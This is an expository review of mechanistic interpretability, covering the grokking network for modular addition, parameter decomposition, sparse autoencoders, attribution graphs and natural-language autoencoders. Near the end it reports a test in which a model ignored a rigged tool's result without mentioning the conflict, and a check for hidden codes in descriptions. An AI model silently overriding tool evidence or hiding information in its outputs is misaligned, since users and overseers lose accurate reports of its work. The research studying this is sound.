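Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess explanations against a longer list of qualities, which they call explanatory virtues. They draw on Bayesian accounts of explanation, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and the view that scientific explanations appeal to general laws. They also apply the list to the "straightforward explanation", their term for a complete record of the network's computation for a given input. The last column gives their verdicts on this explanation.

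| Virtue | What an explanation needs in order to have it | Does the record have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | A continuous chain of causes | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Predictions that could turn out wrong | Yes |
| Consistency | No contradictions | Yes |
| Accuracy | A good fit with the existing data | Yes |
| Precision | Predictions that rule out many possibilities | Yes |
| Descriptiveness | A good fit with each observation on its own | Yes |
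| Power | Precise predictions about single observations | Yes |
| Co-explanation | An account of how the existing observations fit together | No |
| Unification | Predictions that connect different observations | No |
| Prior | Plausibility in light of background theory | No |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description or a short program | No |
| Fruitfulness | Success in predicting new data | No |
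| Hard to vary | No small change that would improve it | No |
| Nomological | General laws or principles | No |

The record has half of these virtues, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider it a poor explanation because it lacks the ones they give the most weight, which are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Their verdict on fruitfulness is debatable. They define fruitfulness as the probability an explanation gives to data that weren't available when someone came up with it. A record for one input doesn't cover any others, but anyone who can run the network can make a new record for any input and predict the output perfectly. The case against the record therefore rests mainly on its lack of simplicity.

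The virtues also overlap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would increase the value of

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here means the probability that the explanation gives to the data. The negative logarithm of that probability is the number of bits it takes to encode the data using the explanation. The formula is therefore the total length from the minimum description length principle with its sign reversed, so an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would reduce that total.

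Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the list to rate several research methods. They rate compact proofs highly but mark down the usual work on circuits for treating each circuit separately and appealing to few general laws. These ratings are their own judgements, and Jaburi also worked on the proofs for group-operation networks.

They say researchers still have to settle how to measure a description's simplicity, and their three options can disagree. Counting entities treats a complicated part and a simple one as equal. The number of bits depends on what the reader already knows. The third option is the length of the shortest program that produces the description. By that measure, even the raw weights of the modulo-113 network are fairly simple, because a short training script can produce them.

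## A worked case: networks that learn addition modulo a number

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out from one network's weights how it adds modulo 113. The rule "(a + b) mod 113" doesn't explain how the network computes the answer. Other teams have been correcting and extending their account since. Some steps from the weights to the explanation only restate the weights, some simplify them, and some add a concept. This network is simple enough that a reader can tell which steps do which.

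### The network and its training

The network is a one-layer transformer. An embedding table gives each number from 0 to 112 its own list of 128 values. Four attention heads combine information about the two numbers, 512 ReLU units process it, and a final set of weights scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the highest-scoring answer.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". A network that had only stored its training pairs could not have answered the rest, so researchers had good reason to expect a general method in the weights.

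### Step 1: writing the embedding as waves

Taking one of the 128 values and listing it for each input from 0 to 112 gives 113 numbers. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this list as a constant plus 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves. A wave's frequency is the number of full cycles it makes over the list.

Two lists of four numbers show what the transform does. Here x is the position in the list, starting from 0.

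| List | Constant | Amount of cos(90°x) | Amount of sin(90°x) | Amount of cos(180°x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 3, 4 | 3.25 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.75 |

Anyone can rebuild either list exactly from its four amounts. At position 2 of the first list, for example, cos(180°) is −1, so the value is 3 − 2 = 1. The transform is a change of basis, so it restates the list, and it works equally well for a list with no pattern, like the second one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same fact in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* to write a network's random starting weights as waves before any training. Being able to write the embedding as waves is therefore not a discovery.

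### Step 2: dropping most of the waves

Only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable size in the trained embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies.

Ignoring the other waves discards some information, and researchers can measure how much. The weights that lead from the 512 units to the scores are almost entirely a mixture of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. The units' activations are less regular. A formula using a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in 433 of the units, but not in the other 79.

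A researcher could get this far without any idea of what the waves are for.

### Step 3: reading the waves as angles

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. This interpretation adds the concept of an angle, since neither the weights nor their waves are labelled as angles.

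Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. On a clock with 12 positions and a frequency of 1, each hour is 30° and the calculation goes as follows:

1. The number 10 becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 3 becomes 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
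2. The cosine of the summed angle is cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, which is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. Its sine is sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b, which is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A point with these coordinates lies at 30°.
3. The score of each candidate c is cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c. For c = 1, at 30°, this is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 before rounding. For c = 2 it is 0.87, and for c = 7, on the opposite side of the clock, it is −1.

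The formula in the last step equals cos(a + b − c), with each number standing for its angle. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The margin over the closest wrong answers is small, though, and shrinks as the modulus grows. With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 1, the wrong answers on either side would score 0.998.

Using more frequencies widens the margin. At a frequency of 5, each step on the 12-hour clock is 150° instead of 30°, so neighbouring numbers are far apart.

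| Distance of c from the right answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now trails by 1 instead of 0.13. The trained network adds five frequencies in the same way. Nanda and colleagues fitted a sum of five such cosines to the network's scores for every pair and candidate, about 1.4 million numbers, and the sum accounted for 95% of their variation. They also found close approximations to the cosine and sine of the summed angle in the activations of the 512 units, as the account requires.

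### What happened when they removed parts

A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the change in its loss. The loss is lower when the network assigns higher probability to the right answers.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 tidy units with their single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
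| Keep only the key-frequency waves in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Pass on only the ten key directions from the units to the scores | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Without the ten directions, the network's loss was higher than 4.73, the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one key frequency from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

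The rows in which the loss fell are harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues treat them as confirmation, and it is reasonable to think that the discarded parts were mostly noise left over from memorising. But a description that performs better than the network describes an improved network. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which networks learned from data with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40%. Idealised models built from the phases of their waves (how far each wave is shifted along) were right 95.8% of the time. The paper concludes that a rough version of the correct algorithm was already there. That may be so, but anyone who judged the networks by the idealised models' accuracy would have badly overestimated what the networks could do.

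The account also helped explain how the network learned, which the rule "(a + b) mod 113" could not have done. Nanda and colleagues tested saved versions of the network from earlier in training, measuring how well each did with only the key frequencies and how well it did without them. The network first memorised, up to about pass 1,400, and then gradually built the general method until about pass 9,400. Its performance appeared to have plateaued during most of that second period. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only afterwards, as the memorised material faded. Because the measurements required the finished network's key frequencies, they could explain the jump afterwards but could not have predicted when it would come.

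### Clocks and pizzas

The Clock algorithm has to multiply a cosine that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a version of the network in which attention was constant and so could not multiply, but it still learned to add modulo 59.

They proposed that this network uses a different method, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the points for 10 and 3 are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The point halfway between them is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoints of other pairs that add up to 1 all lie on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same position as 30°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices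 of the disc, which is why the researchers called the method the Pizza algorithm.

Its weakness is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. In general the Pizza score is

|cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the two points approach opposite sides. For 10 and 3 the factor is 0.26. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close.

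The right answer has the highest score under both formulas, except where the factor is zero, so Zhong and colleagues needed evidence beyond accuracy to tell them apart. When they cut the constant-attention network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% and the errors were concentrated at particular distances between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula only 75%. The ordinary network, which could adjust its attention, showed no such dependence on distance.

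Neither team rejected the waves or the small set of frequencies. Both describe the network as placing the numbers on circles, but they disagree about what it does with the circles next, and the concept applies to that step.

### Numerical integration in the middle layer

Zhong and colleagues observed that the ReLU units double the angle but did not explain how. Yip and colleagues argue that the units do it by numerical integration, summing the areas of thin rectangles under a curve.

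Each unit has a phase, φ. If the midpoint lies in direction m, the unit's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(m + φ)). The unit then adds this activation, multiplied by cos(c + 2φ), to the score of each candidate c. The 2 in this expression is something Yip and colleagues read off the weights, where the phase on the output side was almost exactly twice the phase on the input side. The phases were also spread fairly evenly around the circle. With ever more units, the sum would approach an integral that has an exact value:

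∫ ReLU(cos(m + φ)) × cos(c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2m − c)

The integral runs over all phases from −180° to 180°, measured in radians. The 2m on the right is the doubled angle.

Even eight units are enough for the clock. If their phases are 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and m is 15°, as it is for 10 and 3, then four units are on, with activations of 0.97, 0.5, 0.26 and 0.87. Their contributions add up to give the correct answer, 1, the highest score, 0.80, compared with 0.71 for 0 and 0.67 for 2. The exact integral would have given 0 and 2 equal scores.

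This one idea contains all three kinds of step. The sum over units is what the layer computes. Replacing the sum with an integral is a simplification, with an error of 3% to 5% in the main network. Seeing the units as rectangles under a curve brings in a concept from calculus. The best limits Yip and colleagues could prove on the error were much looser, at 48% to 70%, so the proof explains only part of why the approximation is so good. Only 100 of 151 networks had matching input and output frequencies in every unit. Among those 100, the errors were below 10% in 82% of the cases the researchers checked.

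They also found that the Clock formula fitted all the scores of their main network better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variation against 86%, even though the network should have been a Pizza. This happened because most units also had a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency. That wave contributes most when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza factor vanishes. The network therefore produces scores that look like a Clock's without multiplying anything. Researchers who only fitted formulas to its output would probably have picked the wrong algorithm.

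He and colleagues studied a still simpler network, with no attention at all, and asked how the units' separate contributions combine. They describe the process as majority voting, since each unit's contribution is noisy and most of the noise cancels. Their proof covers an idealised network that squares its sums instead of applying ReLU and has perfectly balanced phases. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, it predicts these scores, up to a common factor:

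| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| 8, the right answer | 10.5 |
| 6, which is 3 + 3 | 4.75 |
| 10, which is 5 + 5 | 4.75 |
| Every other number | −1 |

Nobody could have predicted the false peaks at twice each input from the rule "(a + b) mod 23".

The researchers also took a network trained with ReLU and replaced the ReLU with other functions. With the absolute value or the square of each neuron's summed input, the network still got every answer right. With the sum itself or its cube, accuracy dropped to about 4%, roughly chance for 23 possible answers. This agrees with the analysis by Yip and colleagues, who split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2 and found that the absolute-value part produces the doubling.

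### One algorithm for all of them?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem gives a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The paper argues that units of each frequency similarly narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and that only the right answer is in every group.

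The theorem needs a modulus that splits into smaller factors with no factor in common, so it doesn't apply to 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use it where the modulus allowed. They found a preference for frequencies that divide the modulus, but units with other frequencies behaved similarly. They therefore relaxed the idea from exact groups to "approximate cosets", which are sets of numbers that lie near each other on the circle for a given frequency.

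This account implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements in networks with trainable embeddings fit that well. In many networks, they could also replace the units with simple waves and keep perfect accuracy. But their definition puts no useful limit on how wide an approximate coset may be, so saying that a unit is active on one is a weak claim. They compare the abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. On that view, Clocks and Pizzas could both be real and still share a higher-level description.

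A follow-up with several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and claims that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The researchers downloaded one Clock and one Pizza that Zhong's team had published and compared the inputs to the ReLU units. In both networks, the units of a given frequency arranged the pairs of numbers in the same flat disc, the shape that comes from averaging two points. Statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks also showed almost no difference between the two kinds in this respect.

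This is strong evidence about the first stage of the computation but less conclusive about the rest. The comparison of later layers relies on topology, which counts features such as holes and treats a thin ring and a thick one as the same shape. Zhong and colleagues had used a finer measure of how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means strong dependence, the result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Two networks might start the same way and still differ that much by the end.

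The challenge has not displaced the older account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) builds on the 2023 network and still describes it as running the Clock algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents the trigonometric method as the algorithm that analysis recovers. McCracken and colleagues list things nobody has explained, including why adding a layer or a trainable embedding makes a network switch from using every frequency to using a handful.

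### What the researchers already knew

Probably no one would have found the angles without the Fourier transform, because the raw embedding table spreads each of five circles over 128 columns. The transform made the pattern visible by restating the table exactly, but this restatement explained nothing by itself.

Choosing that restatement took outside knowledge. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. The researchers listed the rows of the table in numerical order because they knew what the symbols stood for. If they had listed the rows in a random order, the transform would have been just as exact, but describing the weights would have required nearly every frequency.

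Multiplication shows how much the order in which numbers are listed matters. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used "all frequencies", with no clear pattern. The paper uses a different set of waves, suited to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and the powers 3¹ to 3⁶ give 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which leaves 5 when divided by 7.) Listing the numbers by exponent instead of by size therefore turns multiplication into addition, which can be done on a clock. These exponents are called discrete logarithms, and a researcher who had never heard of them would have had little reason to try that order.

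The waves were also familiar from mathematics. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) points out that they are the "irreducible representations" of addition modulo a prime, the basic pieces into which mathematicians had long broken such systems. This gives the Fourier account some support independent of any particular network, but it could also bias researchers towards looking for waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that theories of how training produces the waves, including the one by He and colleagues, describe the weights as waves from the outset. Waves can do modular addition, but that doesn't explain why training should arrive at them.

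Prior mathematics can suggest more than one concept for the same facts. One team extended the Fourier account to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of objects. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) then offered a rival account based on dividing the rearrangements into sets. The second team had noticed the same regularities in the activations and thought them "incontrovertible", but did not at first know the reason for them. Wu and colleagues later judged that both accounts were right about individual units but that neither precisely described how the units combine.

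Finally, Nanda and colleagues knew what the network was supposed to compute. They could look for waves in a + b because a + b was the task, and they could rank frequencies by their effect on the loss because they had the right answer for all 12,769 pairs. They still had to do a lot of manual work, and they doubted the approach would scale to larger models without automation.

Circles do turn up in at least one large model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The model uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had not trained it to add, so they had to find the circuit among everything else the model does. But they could still check the circuit against answers they knew, such as that six months after August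 is February.

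## Adding concepts: features, circuits and written labels

A researcher studying a large language model can't start from a single known task, such as addition, and has far more parts to examine. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposition, description and validation. They complain that researchers have often skipped validation and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

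Other researchers choose a concept themselves and then train a probe to find it in the activations, much as DM-TAO searched code for concepts its builders had listed. When researchers find the parts first, it is harder to tell which step introduces the concepts. In most of the cases below, it is the second step, when someone writes down what a part stands for.

### Splitting the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) call a neuron-by-neuron account of a network "perfectly accurate" but needlessly long. They want to split the weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with the network needing as few of them as possible for any one input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers, those weights should form one component, and removing it should change the output only for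 inputs where the network uses that fact.

The network that computes the absolute difference between x and y is small enough to split by hand. Only the weights into its hidden units matter here.

| | Weights into h1 | Weights into h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Component A | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Component B | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Removing A switches off h1, which matters only when x is larger, and removing B switches off h2, which matters only when y is larger. A computer could find this split by trial and error, with the parts labeled only A and B, but a person would still have to supply the phrase "how far x exceeds y".

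Braun and colleagues tested their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. The method estimates how much each component matters for an input, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same goal with less computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the newer method uses smaller components and learns how much each input depends on each one, instead of keeping a fixed number. Each of these components belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one, meaning that it reads a single weighted sum and writes the result in a single direction.

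In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They require the model to keep working when they wholly or partly remove any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need. Only removing all of them at once would be a weaker test, because two pieces might cancel each other out and so appear unnecessary when removed together. Nobody can try every combination, so the method searches for the ones that do the most damage.

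A rank-one piece can still combine separate jobs. In the small network, both hidden units read x − y with opposite signs, so A and B together also form a single rank-one piece. Every input with unequal numbers needs one piece whether or not A and B are merged, so a method that only counts pieces per input does not favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions and added a penalty for pieces that many inputs need. With 1,000 inputs, half needing A and half needing B, the penalty per input is about 10 for the merged piece and 9 for the separate ones, so the method would now keep A and B separate.

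The main decomposition has just under 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needs about 205 of them at each position in a text. All the pieces plus a small remainder add up exactly to the weights of the 24 matrices that the researchers split, so the sum restates the weights at the same level. Keeping only the pieces needed at each position is a simplification, and it raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was fairly robust to a short search for damaging combinations but failed completely against a longer one.

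The pieces have index numbers for names, such as 1.attn.q:308. Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the texts on which this piece is active and worked out that it responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Nothing in the decomposition identifies these words as verbs.

The role of one pair of pieces is easier to read from the weights. The researchers calculated, almost entirely from the weights, how strongly the two interact at different distances in a text. The interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, so the pair must direct attention to recent words. When the researchers removed one of the two, attention to recent words fell sharply. A person can recognize this role from the weights because word order is part of the model's input format, whereas nothing in that format marks a word as a verb.

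### Longer lists of rarely active features

A sparse autoencoder splits up a model's activations instead of its weights. It is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into activations. Researchers train it to reproduce the original activations closely while keeping most of the list at zero. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model can store more features in a layer than the layer has activations, provided that each feature is rarely active.

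Suppose a layer has two activations but uses three features, whose directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are evenly spaced around a circle. For each direction, a simple encoder multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate, adds the products and sets the total to zero if it is negative. The encoder turns the activations (2, 0) into the list (2, 0, 0), and the decoder multiplies the first direction by 2 to recover (2, 0). The list is longer than the original, but only its one nonzero entry needs explaining.

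The scheme works less well when features occur together. If the first two features both have strength 2, their directions add up to the activations (1, 1.73). The encoder turns these into (1, 1, 0), and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), which has the right direction but half the right size.

A transcoder has the same structure, but it learns to predict a feedforward layer's output from that layer's input. (Feedforward layers hold the model's ReLU-like units.) Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder.

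Neither tool is exact. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Other researchers could predict much of the missing part from the original activations, so it isn't just noise. Adding more features reduces the error, but at the extreme every example would have its own feature, and the result would resemble a table of answers. The number of features also depends heavily on the tool. When Bushnaq and colleagues made transcoders larger, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion, while their own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces at all four sizes they tried.

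Autoencoders and transcoders produce numbered features without names, but outside knowledge can affect which features they find. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats did. The researchers who chose the chats made it much more likely that someone would find a feature to label "refusal", even though they didn't put that label in the autoencoder themselves.

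### Which feature affects which

An attribution graph connects features with arrows to show how much each contributed to others and to the model's output. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the basic calculation for transcoder features:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (direction it writes · direction the later feature reads)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and writes in the direction (1, 2), and the later one reads in the direction (2, −0.5), the dot product is 2 − 1 = 1 and the contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The activation changes with the input, while the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights.

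More recent graphs also account for the attention and other nonlinear steps between the two features, treating them as constant for a given input, so each graph describes only that input. Researchers would like to read connections that hold across inputs from the weights, but it is hard to tell which of these connections matter when the model is running. They can average contributions over many texts, but the averages often differ greatly from the raw weights and depend on which texts are used.

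The contributions in an attribution graph are arithmetic, so without written labels the graph would not show what each feature represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The model had worked out an answer before using the tool, and in the attribution graph an "ends in 91" feature from that answer outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

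Replacing the two labels with index numbers leaves every arrow in the graph unchanged. A reader could still see that one feature had more influence than another and predict the effect of removing it, but couldn't tell that the model had used its own answer instead of the tool's. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

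*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for an internal pattern, such as a direction in the activations, and for what the pattern represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern a vehicle and what it represents its content. In these terms, decompositions and graphs identify vehicles and the causal links between them, and labels describe the content.

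Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They think researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. If so, human choices affect the parts as well as the labels. But when researchers build an autoencoder, they mostly choose its sparsity, size and training data, and they don't specify that a particular feature is about bridges.

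### How researchers write and check labels

The usual way to label a feature is to run a large collection of texts through the model, pick out the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. This is the equivalent of concept assignment in software and has similar risks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection the passages came from. People can also find plausible labels for directions chosen arbitrarily, so finding one for a feature isn't evidence that the model uses it.

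Labels can also miss what a feature does. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces that are active mainly on the words just after the start of a text, but the pieces' automatic labels apparently didn't mention this. A program that looks for shared meanings in words can easily overlook that they share a position. Golimblevskaia and colleagues criticize other labels for being so vague that they exclude almost nothing, such as "variety of words on variety of topics".

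In a common check called intruder detection, a language model sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. A high score is evidence that the passages have something in common, but the test doesn't use the feature's label, which could still be wrong. The pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues scored about as well on this test as ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored very weak activations.

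Detection scoring tests a label by giving it to a language model, which then judges whether the feature is active in each of a series of passages. If the label is meant to help explain how a model works, it should also predict how active the feature is, accurately enough for the model to run on those predictions.

### Rewriting a layer in English

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran such a test in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. An automated procedure then wrote a one-sentence label for each feature.

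For each passage and feature, they gave the label and the text to another language model, Llama 3 8B, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. They replaced the true activations with these predictions, which the transcoder's decoder turned into an output for the layer. If the labels had been complete, Pythia would have worked about as well as with the transcoder alone. The full test used 10,000 passages and about 327 million predictions.

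Llama's raw predictions were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose adjusted them to match how often and how strongly each feature is active. They compared the results with earlier versions of Pythia saved during its training. These comparisons are approximate because Pythia's loss on the test passages didn't fall steadily.

| What replaced the layer | Equivalent amount of training |
|---|---|
| The transcoder with its true activations | 25% |
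| The transcoder with adjusted predictions from labels | 10–15% |
| A vector of zeros | About the same as the adjusted predictions |
| The transcoder with unadjusted predictions | Barely any |

The vector of zeros is the important baseline because it amounts to deleting the layer. Ignoring the labels and guessing that no feature was ever active would have worked almost as well as Llama's predictions from the labels. Replacing only some activations didn't solve the problem. When Paulo and Belrose chose the features at random, the predictions did more harm than zeros.

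They blame false alarms for most of the failure. If Llama recognised 99% of the inactive features, it would still wrongly mark more than 300 as active for each token, about ten times the number actually active. It recognised only about 80%, which would mean around 6,500 false alarms per token. A label based on passages where a feature is active may describe those passages well but give a reader little help in ruling out others. The adjustment removed many false alarms but also set many correct predictions to zero.

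The rewritten model did do better than zeros in one variant of the adjustment, which used the empirical distribution of activations as its target. Paulo and Belrose expect that adjusting the predictions with ten times as many passages would help similarly, but checking this would have cost too much. The test also depends on Llama, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes with the same labels. Even so, the labels had to describe only one layer of a small model, and most of them probably looked reasonable beside the passages they came from.

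### Labels from the weights themselves

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried to rely less on both the passages and the labelling model. Their method, WeightLens, uses the fact that a language model's first and last layers link its numbers to words. The embedding table has a row for each token, and the final weights turn activations into a score for each possible next token. These tokens are a little like the names "seat" and "flight" in the airline program, except that they appear only at the network's input and output.

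WeightLens works through the features of a transcoder from the earliest layer to the latest:

1. It compares the direction a feature reads with every row of the embedding table, and keeps the tokens whose match is far stronger than usual. It can also list the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output.
2. It finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and adds their tokens to the list.
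3. It runs each candidate input token through the model by itself and discards those that don't activate the feature.

The method then merges forms of the same word and uses the remaining words as the label. The candidate words come from weights, but the third step runs the model, and the transcoder's own weights come from training on text. Class names read directly from weights have sometimes been wrong, so the extra check of running the model seems sensible.

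Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that WeightLens matches or exceeds existing methods for features that don't depend on context. A feature for a particular word is the easiest case, because the word itself makes a good label. WeightLens can't give a stable label to features that are active only when words occur in a certain arrangement.

CircuitLens, a second method for those features, still uses a language model to write the label. It uses attributions to find which earlier words made a feature active, hides the rest of the passage, and groups passages in which similar parts of the model activated the feature. The labelling model therefore has less irrelevant text to search through, but it still has to supply the concept.

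### Describing activations in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural-language autoencoder represents activations in ordinary text, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a list of numbers, one for each feature. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single point in a text and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

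The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activations and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

A description can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read short texts and wrote down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. This training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The first concepts thus came from another model's guesses about the texts, before the verbalizer had learned anything from reconstruction. In some early runs without this training, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions continued to improve.

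The researchers checked whether readable descriptions might also contain a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly each time. The reconstructor must therefore get most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the words.

The written descriptions are often wrong in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

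Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by changing them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match, then used the reconstructor to turn the difference between the two descriptions into a change in the activations. Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

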